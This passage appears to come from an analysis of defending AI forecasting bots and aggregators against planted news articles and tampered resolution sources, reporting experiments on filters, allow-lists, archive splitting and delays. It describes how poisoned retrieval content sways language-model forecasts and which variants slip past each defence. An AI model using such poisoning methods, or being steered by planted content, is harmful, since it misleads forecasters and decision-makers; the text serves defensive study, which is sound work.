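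Some false stories would get past a careful reviewer. If someone alters one figure in a genuine article, a search for the event will turn up plenty of real reports, so the reviewer will notice the change only by comparing the figures.

If the bots make 20 large moves a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, review takes five hours a day, and someone has to cover nights and weekends. Small moves would go unchecked, so an attacker could try to stay below the review threshold.

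### Automated safeguards

A program can ask a language model whether each passage is fabricated and drop any the model flags. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, this cut forecast reversals from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without an attack. But models can't verify events after their training, so the filter also dropped 34% of genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles. It caught only 35% of genuine articles with one altered fact. The altered articles were less persuasive, reversing 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

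An allow-list restricts a program to approved publishers. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, a list of the 2,000 most common outlets stopped planted articles from unknown sites completely, without making ordinary forecasts less accurate. The list gave no protection when the articles were falsely labeled as coming from approved outlets. A platform would therefore need to verify where a page came from instead of trusting its label. An approved source can also carry a false story, as happened with the fake Walmart release, and a strict list would exclude a small local newspaper that was the first to report real news.

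Planted articles moved the models' forecasts by about 21 percentage points, whether the articles were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure site.

Using different search providers helps the aggregate if it makes the bots' mistakes less alike. Suppose each of ten bots has a 20% chance of finding and accepting a false story. If all ten use the same search results and react alike, there is a 20% chance that they all accept it. If their searches are independent, the chance that more than half do is only 0.6%. Real providers index many of the same pages, so the benefit would be smaller. Giving every bot access to all the providers would hurt the aggregate, because each bot would be more likely to find the story.

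Zhang and Stadie tested a stricter separation within one program by dividing the archive into eight parts, making one forecast from each and taking the median. One fabricated article could then affect only one of the eight forecasts, and reversals fell from 82% to 14%. Reversals rose to 38% when four articles described the same invented event in different ways.

Combining this method with the filter held reversals to 11% against those four articles. Against sixteen copies of an altered genuine article, reversals reached 18%, about twice the rate without an attack. The combination also changed 29% of the program's decisions when there was no attack, compared with 9% for an ordinary rerun. It needed 48 model calls per forecast and works only for a program with its own archive, because nobody can divide up the open web this way.

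An aggregator could also delay large changes, giving other outlets time to confirm or deny a story. If the aggregate should move by 40 percentage points, holding it back worsens the Brier score by 0.16 for each day of delay. If the story is false, the delay improves the score by at most the same amount per day. Delaying every large move therefore improves the average score only if at least half of the stories behind them are false, which seems unlikely on most questions.

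A partial delay is better. If a share f of such moves is false, moving 1 − f of the way while waiting gives the lowest expected Brier score. With one false move in ten, the aggregate should move 90% of the way immediately. A longer delay makes sense mainly when someone will use the forecast to make a large, irreversible decision, since an attacker might need to fool the aggregate for only an hour.

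Alarms that go off when many programs move together have a similar problem, because real news also moves them together. If a season has 500 sudden joint moves and five come from planted stories, 99% of the alarms will be false. The alarm is more useful if it checks the programs' logs and goes off only when most of the programs rely on the same new article. The aggregator can then rerun the programs without that article. If their forecasts return to their earlier level, the whole move depends on the article, and a person can decide whether to trust it. That person will have far fewer cases to review than if they had to check every large move.

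### Tampering with the source that resolves a question

None of these safeguards helps if someone alters the source that decides the answer. Suppose a question depends on a figure in an online database, the true figure would resolve it No, and everyone forecasts a 10% chance of Yes. If someone changes the figure before the platform checks it, so that the question resolves Yes, each honest forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.81. This is true for both people and programs, however their forecasts entered the aggregate.

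The damage can also spread to later questions. An accomplice who forecast 95% gets a score of 0.0025, and an aggregator that weights forecasters by their records will give her more influence. A platform can reduce the risk by naming a second source in advance, saving a copy of the first and waiting a few days before it resolves the question. If it discovers the tampering later, it has to correct the scores and recalculate every weight based on them.
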